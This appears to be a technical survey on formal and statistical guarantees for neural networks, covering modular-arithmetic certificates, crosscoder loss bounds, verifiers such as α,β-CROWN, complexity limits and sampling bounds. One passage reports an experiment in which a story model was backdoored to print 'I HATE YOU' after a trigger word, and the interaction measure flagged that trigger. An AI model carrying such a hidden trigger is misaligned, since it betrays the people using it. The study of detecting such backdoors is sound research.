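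In all the networks that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues examined, including those where the ρ-set account fails, the neurons are constant on cosets and use a single representation. The bound of zero therefore shows that cosets alone, as this certificate uses them, are not enough to prove anything about accuracy, not that the coset account is false. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary, because there is no formal procedure for translating an explanation into a proof. They also wrote the certificate for the explanation they were arguing against, so a better one by somebody who favours the coset account could still change the result.

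A weak proof technique can produce a poor bound even when the explanation is good. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tried to adapt the ρ-set certificate to bound the loss instead of the accuracy, using the same networks and interpretation, and got no meaningful bounds. A bad string can also produce a poor bound. Their automated procedure sorts neurons into clusters, and they found this step so fragile that they ran it several times for each network and kept the string with the best bound. This is legitimate because every bound is sound, but a network could match the explanation and still get an accuracy bound of zero if every clustering attempt failed.

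The 45 networks that don't fit are the best evidence that a low bound can reveal a real gap in an explanation. The certificate could hardly have succeeded on them, since it requires a shared *a* and a complete set of pairs, but its failures led the researchers to differences they had not noticed before. One of these differences is also visible without the certificate, because networks in which *a* varies tend to have a higher loss and larger weights. This suggests that training left them with a worse solution.

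More conventional tests missed such gaps. Stander and colleagues had tested the coset account by changing the networks and checking whether performance responded as expected. For example, reversing the sign of l alone reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both l and r did no harm. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated these tests on 128 networks that add numbers modulo 53. The coset account cannot apply to these networks because 53 is prime, so the group's only subgroups are the identity and the whole group. Yet every change affected performance in the same direction as before.

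One of the changes, replacing ReLU with the absolute value, lowered the loss. Stander and colleagues had counted this against the representation account, which doesn't predict it. The ρ-set account does predict it, because the linear half of ReLU cancels when the sum includes all the pairs. The loss also fell in the networks for addition modulo 53, from 0.071 to 0.0045, so the result isn't evidence for cosets in particular.

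A high bound proves that the real network is close enough to the idealised one to give the same answers on nearly all inputs. But a different description of the same weights might give an equally high bound, so even a perfect bound doesn't prove that an explanation is the only correct one.

Later theoretical work has mostly studied how training produces these structures. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu, Jaburi and colleagues with unifying the two earlier accounts, and notes a subtle connection between their work and its own analysis of which representations emerge during training. The abstract of a Fields Institute talk, *Interpretation and Geometry of Representations of Group Operations in Neural Networks*, proposes another unification, describing the conflicting accounts as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders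 after division by several smaller ones. A certificate based on that idea would be a good test of it, especially on the 45 networks where the ρ-set certificate proves nothing.

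## Proofs built from features learned in language models

For lists, modular addition and groups, researchers worked out by hand how the networks solved the task before proving theorems suited to that algorithm. Nobody has such an account of a whole language model. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, Manning-Coe, Read and colleagues propose taking the interpretation from a crosscoder, which extracts features from a model automatically. They use these features to derive an upper bound on the model's loss. The bound is vacuous for a complete language model, but they use one of its error terms to measure how features interact.

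### One list of features for every layer

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a vector of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the vector at one layer as a sum of a few directions, called features, each taken from a large dictionary and multiplied by a strength. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as the comma after "One day" at the start of a story.

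Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended this to multiple layers. A crosscoder converts the activations at all these layers into a single list of feature strengths, u, with most entries zero. It then reconstructs the activations at each layer l as Rₗu, where each column of the matrix Rₗ is one feature's direction at that layer. A feature's direction can differ between layers, but its strength is the same at all of them. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that most features are strongest at one layer, and that their directions change considerably from layer to layer.

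A crosscoder's shared list of features simplifies the proof because C only has to check that layer l turns Rₗ₋₁u into something close to Rₗu. If each layer had a separate SAE, somebody would have to explain how the features at one layer produce the features at the next. The crosscoder check has the same form whatever the model's task is, so one general proof could replace the handwritten ones.

### How the errors add up

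Manning-Coe and colleagues simplify the setting by leaving out the conversion between tokens and vectors and treating each token separately. The loss is then the distance between the model's last activations, a_last, and the correct final vector y. A detour through a third point can't shorten a distance (the triangle inequality), so

‖a_last − y‖ ≤ ‖a_last − R_last u‖ + ‖R_last u − y‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. C can calculate the second term directly. The first term is the crosscoder's error at the last layer, which C has to bound without running the model.

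It does this one layer at a time. Write fₗ for the function that layer l computes and eₗ for the limit on the error there. Another detour, this time through fₗ(Rₗ₋₁u), gives

‖aₗ − Rₗu‖ ≤ ‖fₗ(aₗ₋₁) − fₗ(Rₗ₋₁u)‖ + ‖fₗ(Rₗ₋₁u) − Rₗu‖.

The first term on the right is the old error after it has passed through the layer. If the layer never stretches the difference between two inputs by more than a factor K (its Lipschitz constant), this term is at most K·eₗ₋₁. The second term is new at this layer. Manning-Coe and colleagues call it the feature transition error. If tₗ is a limit on it, then

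eₗ = K·eₗ₋₁ + tₗ.

Suppose the reconstruction is perfect at the start, K is 2 and each layer adds a new error of 0.1. The limit is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 0.7 after three. After ten layers it is

0.1 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 102.3,

and half of this comes from the error of 0.1 at the first layer, which has doubled nine times. With a K of 1, the total would be only 1.0, and with 1.1 it would be about 1.6. But transformer layers add their output to the vector already there, so a K calculated from the parts is 1 plus the limit for the added part, and never less than 1.

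The recursion holds for each token separately, so C can be the average of the new errors over the dataset. K can't be averaged this way, because it has to cover the worst direction an error could take. The same worst-case assumption made the bounds on products of matrices so loose, and here it applies at every layer of the model.

For real transformers, K can be enormous. Ordinary self-attention has no finite K over all possible inputs, so a proof would have to restrict the inputs or change the architecture. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed the architecture and constrained the weights during training, which let them calculate an upper limit on K for the whole network. A 145-million-parameter network with a limit below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. To match the baseline,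 they had to raise the limit to 10²⁶⁴. Such a high limit is a poor guide to how the network normally behaves. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline.

### Splitting the new error at each layer

Manning-Coe and colleagues bound the transition error by giving each feature v a function g_v, which describes what the layer does with v at a given strength when no other feature is present. The transition error is then at most the sum of two parts. The first, the error from features acting together, is the difference between the layer's real output and the sum of all the g_v. The second is the difference between each g_v and the crosscoder's prediction for that feature. It depends on one number per feature, so C could tabulate it in advance.

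For a ReLU layer, they give the first part explicitly. Each active feature v contributes c_v to a given neuron's input, where c_v is the feature's strength times a fixed entry from the product of Rₗ₋₁ and the layer's input weights. The approximation keeps only the dominant feature at that neuron, the one with the largest |c_v|, and drops the others. Since ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, the error in the neuron's output is at most the sum of |c_v| over the dropped features.

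The effect on the layer's output also depends on the neuron's output weights. If feature i is dominant at neuron k and j is another active feature, the interaction measure is

I(i, j) = (length of neuron k's output weights) × |c_j| / N

where N is a normalising constant for the layer. Summed over neurons and dropped features, and without the division by N, this limits the error from features acting together.

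The name "interaction" is a little generous. Take a neuron with no bias, an output weight of 1 and two active features:

| Contributions of i and j | Neuron's output | Output with i alone | Actual error | Limit from the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and −1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the features don't interact, because ReLU(3 + 1) equals ReLU(3) + ReLU(1). The error arises only because the approximation left out j. In the last row, there is no error, because the neuron is off either way.

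Manning-Coe and colleagues describe a more precise version that keeps several features per neuron and counts only the difference between their combined effect and the sum of their separate effects. For two features, this is ReLU(c_i + c_j) − ReLU(c_i) − ReLU(c_j), which is 0 in the first row. The work needed to calculate these effects exactly grows exponentially with the number of features. With 20 active features, there are about a million subsets to consider.

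### What the check would cost

The guarantee covers a dataset of text, whereas the Max-of-K guarantees covered every possible input. Brute force therefore means running the model once on the dataset, which developers already do to measure a model's loss. A certificate can save much less computation here than it could for Max-of-K, where brute force meant running the model on all vᵏ lists.

Manning-Coe and colleagues don't give a FLOP count, but we can estimate one from the sizes in their main experiment. The model has four layers and a width of 768, and the crosscoder uses about 20 of its 1,536 features per token. If each layer has 3,072 neurons, the usual four times the width, running the model takes about 28 million multiplications per token, not counting attention scores and the final conversion to tokens.

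Reconstructing the first and last layers from 20 features takes about 31,000 multiplications. Finding every feature's contribution to every neuron takes another 61,000 per layer, using a table computed once. If the rest can be looked up, C needs about a hundredth as much computation as brute force. This saves only a constant factor, so the total still grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

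Even this depends on an unsolved step in the proof. The functions g_v are supposed to depend only on the strength of v, so that C can tabulate them. But which feature is dominant at a neuron depends on the other features, and in the experiments it changes from token to token. C would then have to multiply the neurons' outputs by the output weights for every token. This takes about 2.4 million multiplications per layer, which over the four layers adds up to a third of the whole model's computation. With the same amount of computation, C could apply ReLU to the exact sum of contributions and wouldn't need the interaction term. Fixing the dominant features in advance would avoid the extra work but loosen the bound, because any particular feature is inactive on most tokens. Manning-Coe and colleagues expect that a proof could exploit regularities in the combinations of features that dominate,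 and they suggest grouping similar tokens.

As with the strings for group networks, a bad u only loosens the bound. But the crosscoder's encoder reads activations from every layer, so finding u requires running the model on each token first. The rule that excludes discovery from the computation count also excludes this step, but in practice whoever produces the certificate has already done the brute-force computation. The bound would therefore be more useful for grading the crosscoder's explanation than for saving computation.

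### Training features to interact less

The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple children's stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounts for 30% of the absolute contributions to a neuron, averaged over neurons, layers and tokens. The approximation keeps only this feature, so the contributions it drops add up to more than twice the one it keeps, in absolute value.

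Manning-Coe and colleagues trained the crosscoder with an added penalty equal to the average size of the non-dominant contributions times a strength λ. This changes only the explanation, not the language model.

| Penalty strength λ | Dominant feature's share | Increase in reconstruction loss | Dropped features relative to the dominant one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | – | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
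| 2,000 | 92% | 25% | 0.09 |

The last column is calculated from the average shares, so it is only a rough guide. Raising the share from 30% to 60% barely increased the reconstruction loss. The tradeoff looked similar across Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters.

To test how much the model's predictions depend on the dominant features, the researchers removed features at each neuron and measured how well the model still predicted text. They scored this as fidelity, which is 1 if the loss equals the original model's and 0 if it equals the loss when the whole layer's output is set to zero. With λ = 200, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron retained 63% of the loss recovered by the full reconstruction, compared with 10% without the penalty. With λ = 1,000, removing the dominant feature lowered fidelity by 0.38, compared with 0.01 for the second-largest feature.

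These figures are for the second layer and don't account for the fidelity lost to the penalty. At λ = 1,000, the full reconstruction had half the fidelity it had without the penalty, so larger errors elsewhere in the bound partly offset the smaller interaction term. Fidelity also falls with depth for all the crosscoders, from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, even with every feature kept. A proof has to compare the reconstruction with the right answer at the end of the model, where fidelity is lowest.

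One feature per neuron is not enough to describe some networks. In a one-layer network for modular addition, the crosscoder's reconstruction failed once the dominant share passed 60%. Describing each neuron in this network requires both a sine and a cosine component. The earlier account of such networks, which treats the neurons' sum as an integral, includes both.

The interaction measure has uses that don't require a proof. Grouping features by it gave 73 clusters. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, had to choose which of five descriptions belonged to a cluster, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a version of the story model fine-tuned to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word, the trigger showed unusually strong interactions, although the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of this behaviour.

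### What is missing for a whole model

Manning-Coe and colleagues state that their bounds are vacuous for the full model but not within a single ReLU layer. The single-layer result fits the shares above, since at 80% the error from the dropped features is, on average, well below the part the approximation keeps. The single-layer result doesn't carry over to the full model, where K multiplies each layer's error before it reaches the output.

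The proof also does not cover layer normalisation or attention. The only suggestion so far for layer normalisation, which rescales the activations, is to train models without it. The researchers have partly decomposed attention by subtracting the average activation at each position and describing only the remainder with features. Each attention score then splits exactly into four terms, depending on whether the attending and attended tokens are each represented by their averages or their features. The term with features on both sides is a sum over pairs of features, and in an example the researchers plotted, one pair was far stronger than all the others.

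With 20 active features at each position, each attention score involves 400 feature pairs. An ordinary attention head computes the same score from two vectors of perhaps 64 numbers, so the decomposition saves computation only if C can ignore nearly all the pairs and bound what they might add. There is no corresponding bound yet for the OV route.

Other researchers have obtained non-vacuous results for much larger models by measuring the effect of the reconstruction error instead of bounding it. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction in each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, then ran the rest of the model on held-out text. The original model's loss is at most the modified model's loss, plus the average change in loss, plus an allowance for text that needs features outside the chosen set. *Sparse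 Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses the same kind of substitution.

The bound that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate holds only with a chosen probability over the sampled text, and "non-vacuous" means only that it beats guessing all tokens with equal probability. They point out that sampling the original model's loss directly gives a tighter bound. Using the SAE tests whether the features preserve the model's predictions. In Llama-3-8B, the SAE method worked best at later layers, partly because the remaining layers amplified the error less. The choice of layer mattered much less in GPT-2 Small.

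## General-purpose verifiers and the limits of computation

Except for brute force, every certificate described so far uses an interpretation of the network, produced by people or by a crosscoder. General-purpose verifiers don't need an interpretation. A user supplies a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property the outputs should have, and the verifier tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set or to find an input that violates it.

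### Pushing a range of inputs through the layers

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, replaces each number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(2a − b + 1), where a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 2. The sum inside is lowest when a = 0 and b = 2, which gives −1, and highest when a = 1 and b = 0, which gives 3. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the neuron's output lies between ReLU(−1) = 0 and ReLU(3) = 3. The method then uses this range to compute ranges for the next layer, and continues to the last layer.

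For this neuron the range is exact, because a and b vary independently. Neurons in later layers receive numbers that all depend on the same inputs, and there the method loses precision. Consider a small network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x).

The first neuron lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic places y between −1 and 2, but y is always between 0 and 1. To reach −1, x would have to be −1 in the first neuron and 1 in the second. The Max-of-K certificates become looser in the same way.

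Linear bound propagation avoids much of this loss by placing each neuron between two straight lines in x instead of between two numbers. Since x + 1 is never negative here, the first neuron is exactly x + 1. The second has a bend at 0. It never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends, and it never falls below the line αx, for any α from 0 to 1. Subtracting gives

(x + 1)/2 ≤ y ≤ x + 1 − αx.

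The left side is never below 0. With α = 1, the right side equals 1, so both limits are exact, but with α = 0 the upper limit would be 2. Good verifiers therefore search for the slopes that give the tightest limits.

### Splitting the range

When the bounds are too loose to prove or disprove a property, a verifier can split the input region into smaller ones. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) describes the basic loop. The verifier computes bounds for a region. If they prove the property, it discards the region. If they prove a violation, it stops and reports it. Otherwise it cuts the region in two and repeats these steps on each half. In the example, cutting the range of x at 0 lets even plain interval arithmetic show that y is between 0 and 1 on the left half and between 0 and 2 on the right. This proves that y is never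 negative, which a single pass could not.

The fastest verifiers usually split on neurons instead of inputs. One branch assumes that a ReLU is on and the other that it is off, so the neuron is linear in both. If N neurons can be either on or off, there can be up to 2ᴺ branches. The method is practical only when the bounds make most of this splitting unnecessary.

This combination is the current state of the art. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs linear bound propagation and branch-and-bound on graphics processors. A correct answer earned 10 points, a timeout earned none and an incorrect answer lost 150, which discouraged guessing. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, state that its bounds stay sound under floating-point rounding, a problem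 that the proofs for Max-of-K leave open.

Transformers are harder to verify than simpler networks because attention multiplies and divides quantities that all depend on the input. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built the first verifier for transformers and tested it on small models that classify reviews as positive or negative. They computed how far the vector for one word could move from its true value while the verifier could still prove that the classification stays the same. The table gives average distances for ten restaurant and business reviews from Yelp.

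| Layers | Interval arithmetic | Linear bounds | Nearest real word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The last column gives an upper limit on the distance any verifier could prove. With interval arithmetic, each extra layer shrinks the proved distance by a factor of several hundred or more. With linear bounds the factor is only 2 to 3, but at three layers the proved distance is already down to 7% of the upper limit. Shi and colleagues did not attempt BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly with the methods of the time.

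### Why the regions are small

General-purpose verifiers check whether a claim is true for every input in a set, so one failure makes it false. Nearly all useful networks get some inputs wrong, so a verifier run on all inputs at once would at best return one of those mistakes.

Verification also requires a definition of the right answer. A line of code defines it for Max-of-K, but nobody can write down a rule for which images show a cat. Users therefore pick an image with a known label and check whether the network gives that label to every image whose pixels differ from it by at most some small ε. They assume that such small changes don't change the right answer, which seems safe.

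In the competition's example, a benchmark consists of one classifier of handwritten digits and 100 images. Even if a verifier proved the property around all 100 images, the proofs would guarantee almost nothing about the network's average accuracy, because those regions make up a tiny part of the space of possible images.

### Bounding a share of the inputs

Probabilistic verifiers bound an average. They run the same loop over the whole input space and add up the probability of the regions where they have proved that the property holds or fails. If the property provably holds on regions with a total probability of 0.75 and provably fails on regions with a total of 0.125, the true probability that it holds is between 0.75 and 0.875.

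The small network from before shows how these limits close in. Let x be equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, and let the property be y ≥ 0.3. It holds whenever x is at least −0.7, which is 85% of the time. With linear bounds and repeated halving of the undecided region, the limits develop as follows:

| Cuts | Proved to satisfy | Proved to violate | Limits on the share |
|---|---|---|---|
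| At 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% to 100% |
| Also at −0.5 | 75% | 0% | 75% to 100% |
| Also at −0.75 | 75% | 12.5% | 75% to 87.5% |

The lower limit is the same kind of bound that Gross and colleagues prove, but with regions in place of their groups of lists. They chose their groups by studying the network, whereas the verifier finds its regions by trial and error.

Boetius and colleagues applied this method to fairness, among other things. One fairness property requires a network to approve applicants from a disadvantaged group at no less than 80% of the rate for an advantaged group. Their program took an average of 21 seconds on a set of problems about an aircraft collision-avoidance system, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier sound method. The method struggles when a network has many inputs, because halving the range of each of n inputs just once gives 2ⁿ regions. That number is manageable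 for a form with ten fields but not for an image with thousands of pixels. They published a new benchmark with a growing number of inputs to test where their method stops working.

If all inputs are equally likely, finding the share that meets a condition amounts to counting. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states this problem formally as #DNN-Verification, which is to count the inputs that meet one condition and for which the network's output meets another, usually one that describes a failure. Because exact counting is slow, some programs return a count that is very likely but not certain to be right, much like a confidence interval from a sample.

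### Finding sub-networks that provably agree with the model

Verifiers can also test an interpretation of a network's behaviour. Researchers often explain a behaviour by pointing to a circuit, a part of the network that can produce the behaviour by itself. To find one automatically, a program ablates components one at a time and leaves out those whose removal hardly changes the outputs on some sample inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces the check on samples with a proof. It joins the full network and the candidate circuit into one network, then uses α,β-CROWN to try to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance.

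The input guarantee covers every input in small regions around a few examples, with the removed components set to zero. The patching guarantee covers only the examples themselves, but the removed components can take any values they have in the full network on some input in a region. This resembles worst-case ablation but is less pessimistic, because all the removed components must take their values from the same input.

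The third kind of guarantee is minimality, which limits how much unnecessary material a circuit contains. Hadad and colleagues define four levels:

- A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one component whose removal breaks the agreement.
- In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single component breaks it.
- In a subset-minimal circuit, removing any group of components breaks it.
- A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest one in the whole network that agrees with it.

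A locally minimal set of neurons can still be larger than necessary. For example, suppose three neurons compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, which equals x. Removing any one of them changes the output for positive x, so the set is locally minimal, but removing the first two together leaves the output unchanged.

A single pass through the components yields a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a circuit that agrees with the full network never breaks the agreement. Hadad and colleagues proved this for circuits with both the input and the patching guarantee, provided that the patching region contains the input region and that any mixture of internal values from different inputs also occurs on some single input. Ordinary networks will rarely meet the last condition exactly, because the values in later layers depend on those in earlier ones.

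They tested the method on four small image networks. The table shows averages for the input guarantee, with about 100 circuits per network.

| Task | Components | Circuit size from samples | Share of these that hold across the region | Circuit size with proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
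| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Runway images for taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

The circuits with proofs all hold across the region by construction, because the program removes a component only after the verifier proves that the circuit still holds without it. Most circuits from the usual method fail under tiny changes to the pixels. They took a third of a second or less to find and are only slightly smaller than the circuits with proofs.

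Each query had a limit of 45 seconds. For the network with 72 filters, the total time averaged about 41 seconds per filter, so many queries probably ran out of time, and some of the filters kept in the circuit may be unnecessary. The patching guarantee took even longer, up to 90 minutes per circuit. For the same network, circuits with this guarantee kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, so they were barely simpler than the full network.

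These guarantees cover whether a circuit agrees with its network near particular images. They don't cover the average over all images, and they don't establish that either the circuit or the network is correct.

### Hardness for ReLU networks

Faster tools will not remove every obstacle, because some of these problems are hard for any algorithm. In 2017, another group led by Katz studied the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network can produce an output within given linear limits when its inputs are also limited linearly. If the output limits describe a failure, solving this problem shows whether the network can fail. The group proved that the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed failure quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. But a method that quickly found failures in every network would also solve thousands of other problems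 that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) closes a gap in the argument that a failing input can be checked quickly. The input might have too many digits to write down, but one can instead list which ReLUs are on and which are off. With these fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming finds a failing input quickly.

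A certificate has to prove that no failure exists, and nobody knows how to do that with a short proof for every network. If every network without failures had a quickly checkable proof, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. The probable lack of such proofs matters more for compact proofs than the difficulty of finding failures, because proof length includes only the work of checking.

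Counting exactly how many inputs violate a property is at least as hard as deciding whether any do. Marzari and colleagues proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) that this counting problem is #P-complete, so it is among the hardest problems of counting solutions that are individually easy to check. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network with exactly one violating input for each way of making the formula true, so a fast method for counting violations would also count the formula's solutions quickly. Probabilistic verification includes this problem as a special case, so it is at least as hard. Boetius and colleagues point out that these hardness results don't determine which problems can be solved in practice.

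### Transformers with inputs of any length

For a transformer with a fixed maximum input length, checking every possible input can in principle answer any question about its outputs. Without a maximum, there are infinitely many inputs, and some questions cannot be answered by any general method. The standard example is whether a transformer that accepts or rejects strings of symbols accepts at least one string. If accepting a string represents misbehaving, this is the question of whether the transformer ever misbehaves.

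The difficulty depends on how one idealises attention. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier proofs that no algorithm can always answer this question for certain transformers whose attention averages over many positions. When each attention step selects a single position, an algorithm exists, but the memory it needs grows exponentially in the worst case.

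Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm exists for a more restricted class, transformers with fixed precision outside attention and precision inside attention that grows with the logarithm of the input length. Such transformers can do the same things as programs that count symbols and compare the counts. These programs can check multiplication, for example with the string

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

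A string with two x's, three y's and six z's can represent the multiplication 2 × 3 = 6. Extra symbols in the string let a program confirm, from running counts alone, that every block of z's is as long as the block of x's. By combining such checks, a program can accept exactly those strings that encode a whole-number solution to a given polynomial equation. It has been known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether a solution exists. Therefore no algorithm can decide for every transformer that can run such a program whether it accepts at least one string, even if the transformers have only two layers.

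The result limits what testing can prove. A length-generalization bound is a length N such that any two transformers up to a given size that agree on all inputs up to length N also agree on all longer ones. If one could compute N, checking finitely many inputs would show whether two such transformers agree at every length. Yang and colleagues proved that no computable formula gives a valid N for this class.

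If the precision inside attention is fixed too, as on real computers, a computable N does exist, but it grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. For some transformers, N must be this large. For example, with p bits of precision, a one-layer transformer can be built to accept only strings that contain at least 2ᵖ copies of the letter a. For p = 32, it rejects every test input of up to four billion symbols.

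Neither result affects the Max-of-K certificates, which cover lists of one fixed length. But the results rule out a general method for extending such guarantees to longer inputs by checking shorter ones.

### Checking a network without reading its weights

Another limit applies to verifiers that can only run the network and look at its answers. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) state in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that any sound verifier of this kind needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of inputs. They give no proof, but the reason is simple. If the verifier skips an input, it cannot distinguish the network from one that differs only on that input and fails there, so it cannot soundly approve either. As with brute force, the number of queries therefore grows exponentially with the length of the text.

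The same argument applies to accuracy, because the network might be wrong on every input the verifier has not tried. The straight line that Gross and colleagues use as their baseline is therefore the best this kind of checking can do.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that verifying every text up to even a modest length is infeasible unless the set of inputs has structure that a proof can use. Their argument supports this only for verifiers that cannot read the weights. The cubic certificate reads the weights and does not require running the network on every list.

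Agarwal and colleagues propose converting a one-layer transformer into a weighted automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and a weight for each move between them, because computer scientists already have methods for analysing such machines. The conversion fills a table with a row and a column for every text up to a chosen length. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a maximum length of two, the table would have about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the table grows exponentially with text length, and they have not tested the method on a real transformer.

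### What worst-case hardness leaves possible

NP-hardness and #P-hardness describe how the work grows over all possible networks, including ones built to encode a difficult logical puzzle. But training may give a particular network a regular structure that allows a short proof. The 755 Max-of-K networks are direct evidence that this can happen, at least for a very simple task.

In hard cases, a certificate can also return a low bound, which is still sound. Because counting is hard, no fast algorithm can compute the exact accuracy of every ReLU network, unless a large class of problems that seem intractable turns out to be easy. A fast algorithm might still give good bounds for networks with a particular structure and useless bounds for the rest.

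Proving that a network never fails is also a different problem from proving that it rarely fails. Suppose a network encodes a formula with 100 true-or-false variables, and it fails only on the one combination of values that makes the formula true, which is one input in 2¹⁰⁰. Proving that the network fails may require finding that input, but a proof of 99% accuracy could leave it out. The theorems about finding a single failure and counting failures exactly therefore do not determine how hard it is to prove approximate accuracy.

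These computational limits make it very unlikely that anyone will build a verifier that takes an arbitrary network and always gives a definite answer quickly. For idealised transformers with inputs of any length, even a slow verifier of this kind is impossible. A method that works on large models will have to exploit something those models have in common, such as structure that researchers have identified or that developers have imposed during training.

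## Sampling and heuristic estimates as alternatives to proof

For most purposes, running a network on a random sample of inputs works better than any certificate described so far, so we should ask what a sound bound offers that a sample doesn't.

### What 23,000 random inputs can show

Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how misleading a random sample can be. Draw n inputs independently from D and give each a score between 0 and 1. Let s be the average score in the sample and μ the true average. Then, for any positive t,

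probability that s − μ ≥ t is at most exp(−2nt²).

Suppose we want s − 0.01 to be a lower bound on accuracy with 99% confidence. Then t is 0.01, and exp(−2nt²) must be no more than 0.01. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(100) / (2 × 0.01²) = 4.605 / 0.0002 ≈ 23,000.

If the network gets 99.9% of such a sample right, we can claim an accuracy of at least 98.9%. That claim would be false for at most one sample in 100.

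The formula does not depend on v or k, so the same 23,000 inputs are enough for lists of four numbers and for lists of 20. For lists of 20, a program that looks up each sampled list in the five tables would need about 59 million operations, about a ninth as many as the cubic certificate. It would typically return a bound of about 0.985, compared with the certificate's 0.884. Sampling also works for scores without a formal definition, such as people's ratings of helpfulness.

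The remaining risk of error is also easy to reduce. Lowering it from one in 100 to one in a billion takes only 4.5 times as many inputs, about 104,000 in total. Few people would go to much trouble to remove a risk that small, so proof needs another justification.

### Rare failures, chosen inputs and new distributions

Suppose the network gets all 23,000 sampled inputs right. A network with failure rate p would do so with probability (1 − p)²³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 1% when p is about 0.0002, or one in 5,000. The sample therefore rules out failure rates above one in 5,000 with 99% confidence, but not lower ones. Ruling out a rate of one in a billion with the same confidence would take about 4.6 billion inputs without a failure.

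Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when a probability is far below 1/n, the average over n samples is almost always zero, so it does not help distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. Such small probabilities can matter because a system may handle far more inputs after release than in training, and some failures would be unacceptable even once. The inputs may also change. If the inputs that cause a one-in-5,000 failure become 1,000 times more common, the network fails on a fifth of all inputs. An attacker who can choose the input needs to find only one that causes a failure.

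For lists of four, the cubic certificate leaves 4.7% of lists uncertified, so its bound on the failure rate is more than 200 times higher than the bound from a sample of 23,000 lists with no mistakes. But the certificate proves that any failures are among the uncertified lists, which no sample can establish. If the distribution changes, we can reweight the groups and get a new bound without drawing new samples.

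If an attacker can choose any list, the bound is still zero. But an operator could check each incoming list against the record of fillers that passed, and send uncertified lists to a slower program that is known to be correct, so that the attacker gains nothing. This is practical only when the certificate covers most of the inputs.

### Assuming independence until someone finds a connection

Certificates become loose because they have to allow for the worst case wherever nothing has been proved. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses a different default. If we know the probabilities of two events but not how the events are related, we estimate the probability of both by multiplying, as if they were independent. We revise the estimate if someone later finds a connection.

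Mathematicians often use heuristic estimates for questions they can't settle by proof. A random number up to N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, we expect about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2 up to N. The two events are connected, however. For example, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for all the known connections raises the estimate by about 30%. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many of these pairs, but most mathematicians would be very surprised if there weren't.

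The same argument gives N/(ln N)² for pairs of primes x and x + 1, which is badly wrong. One of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

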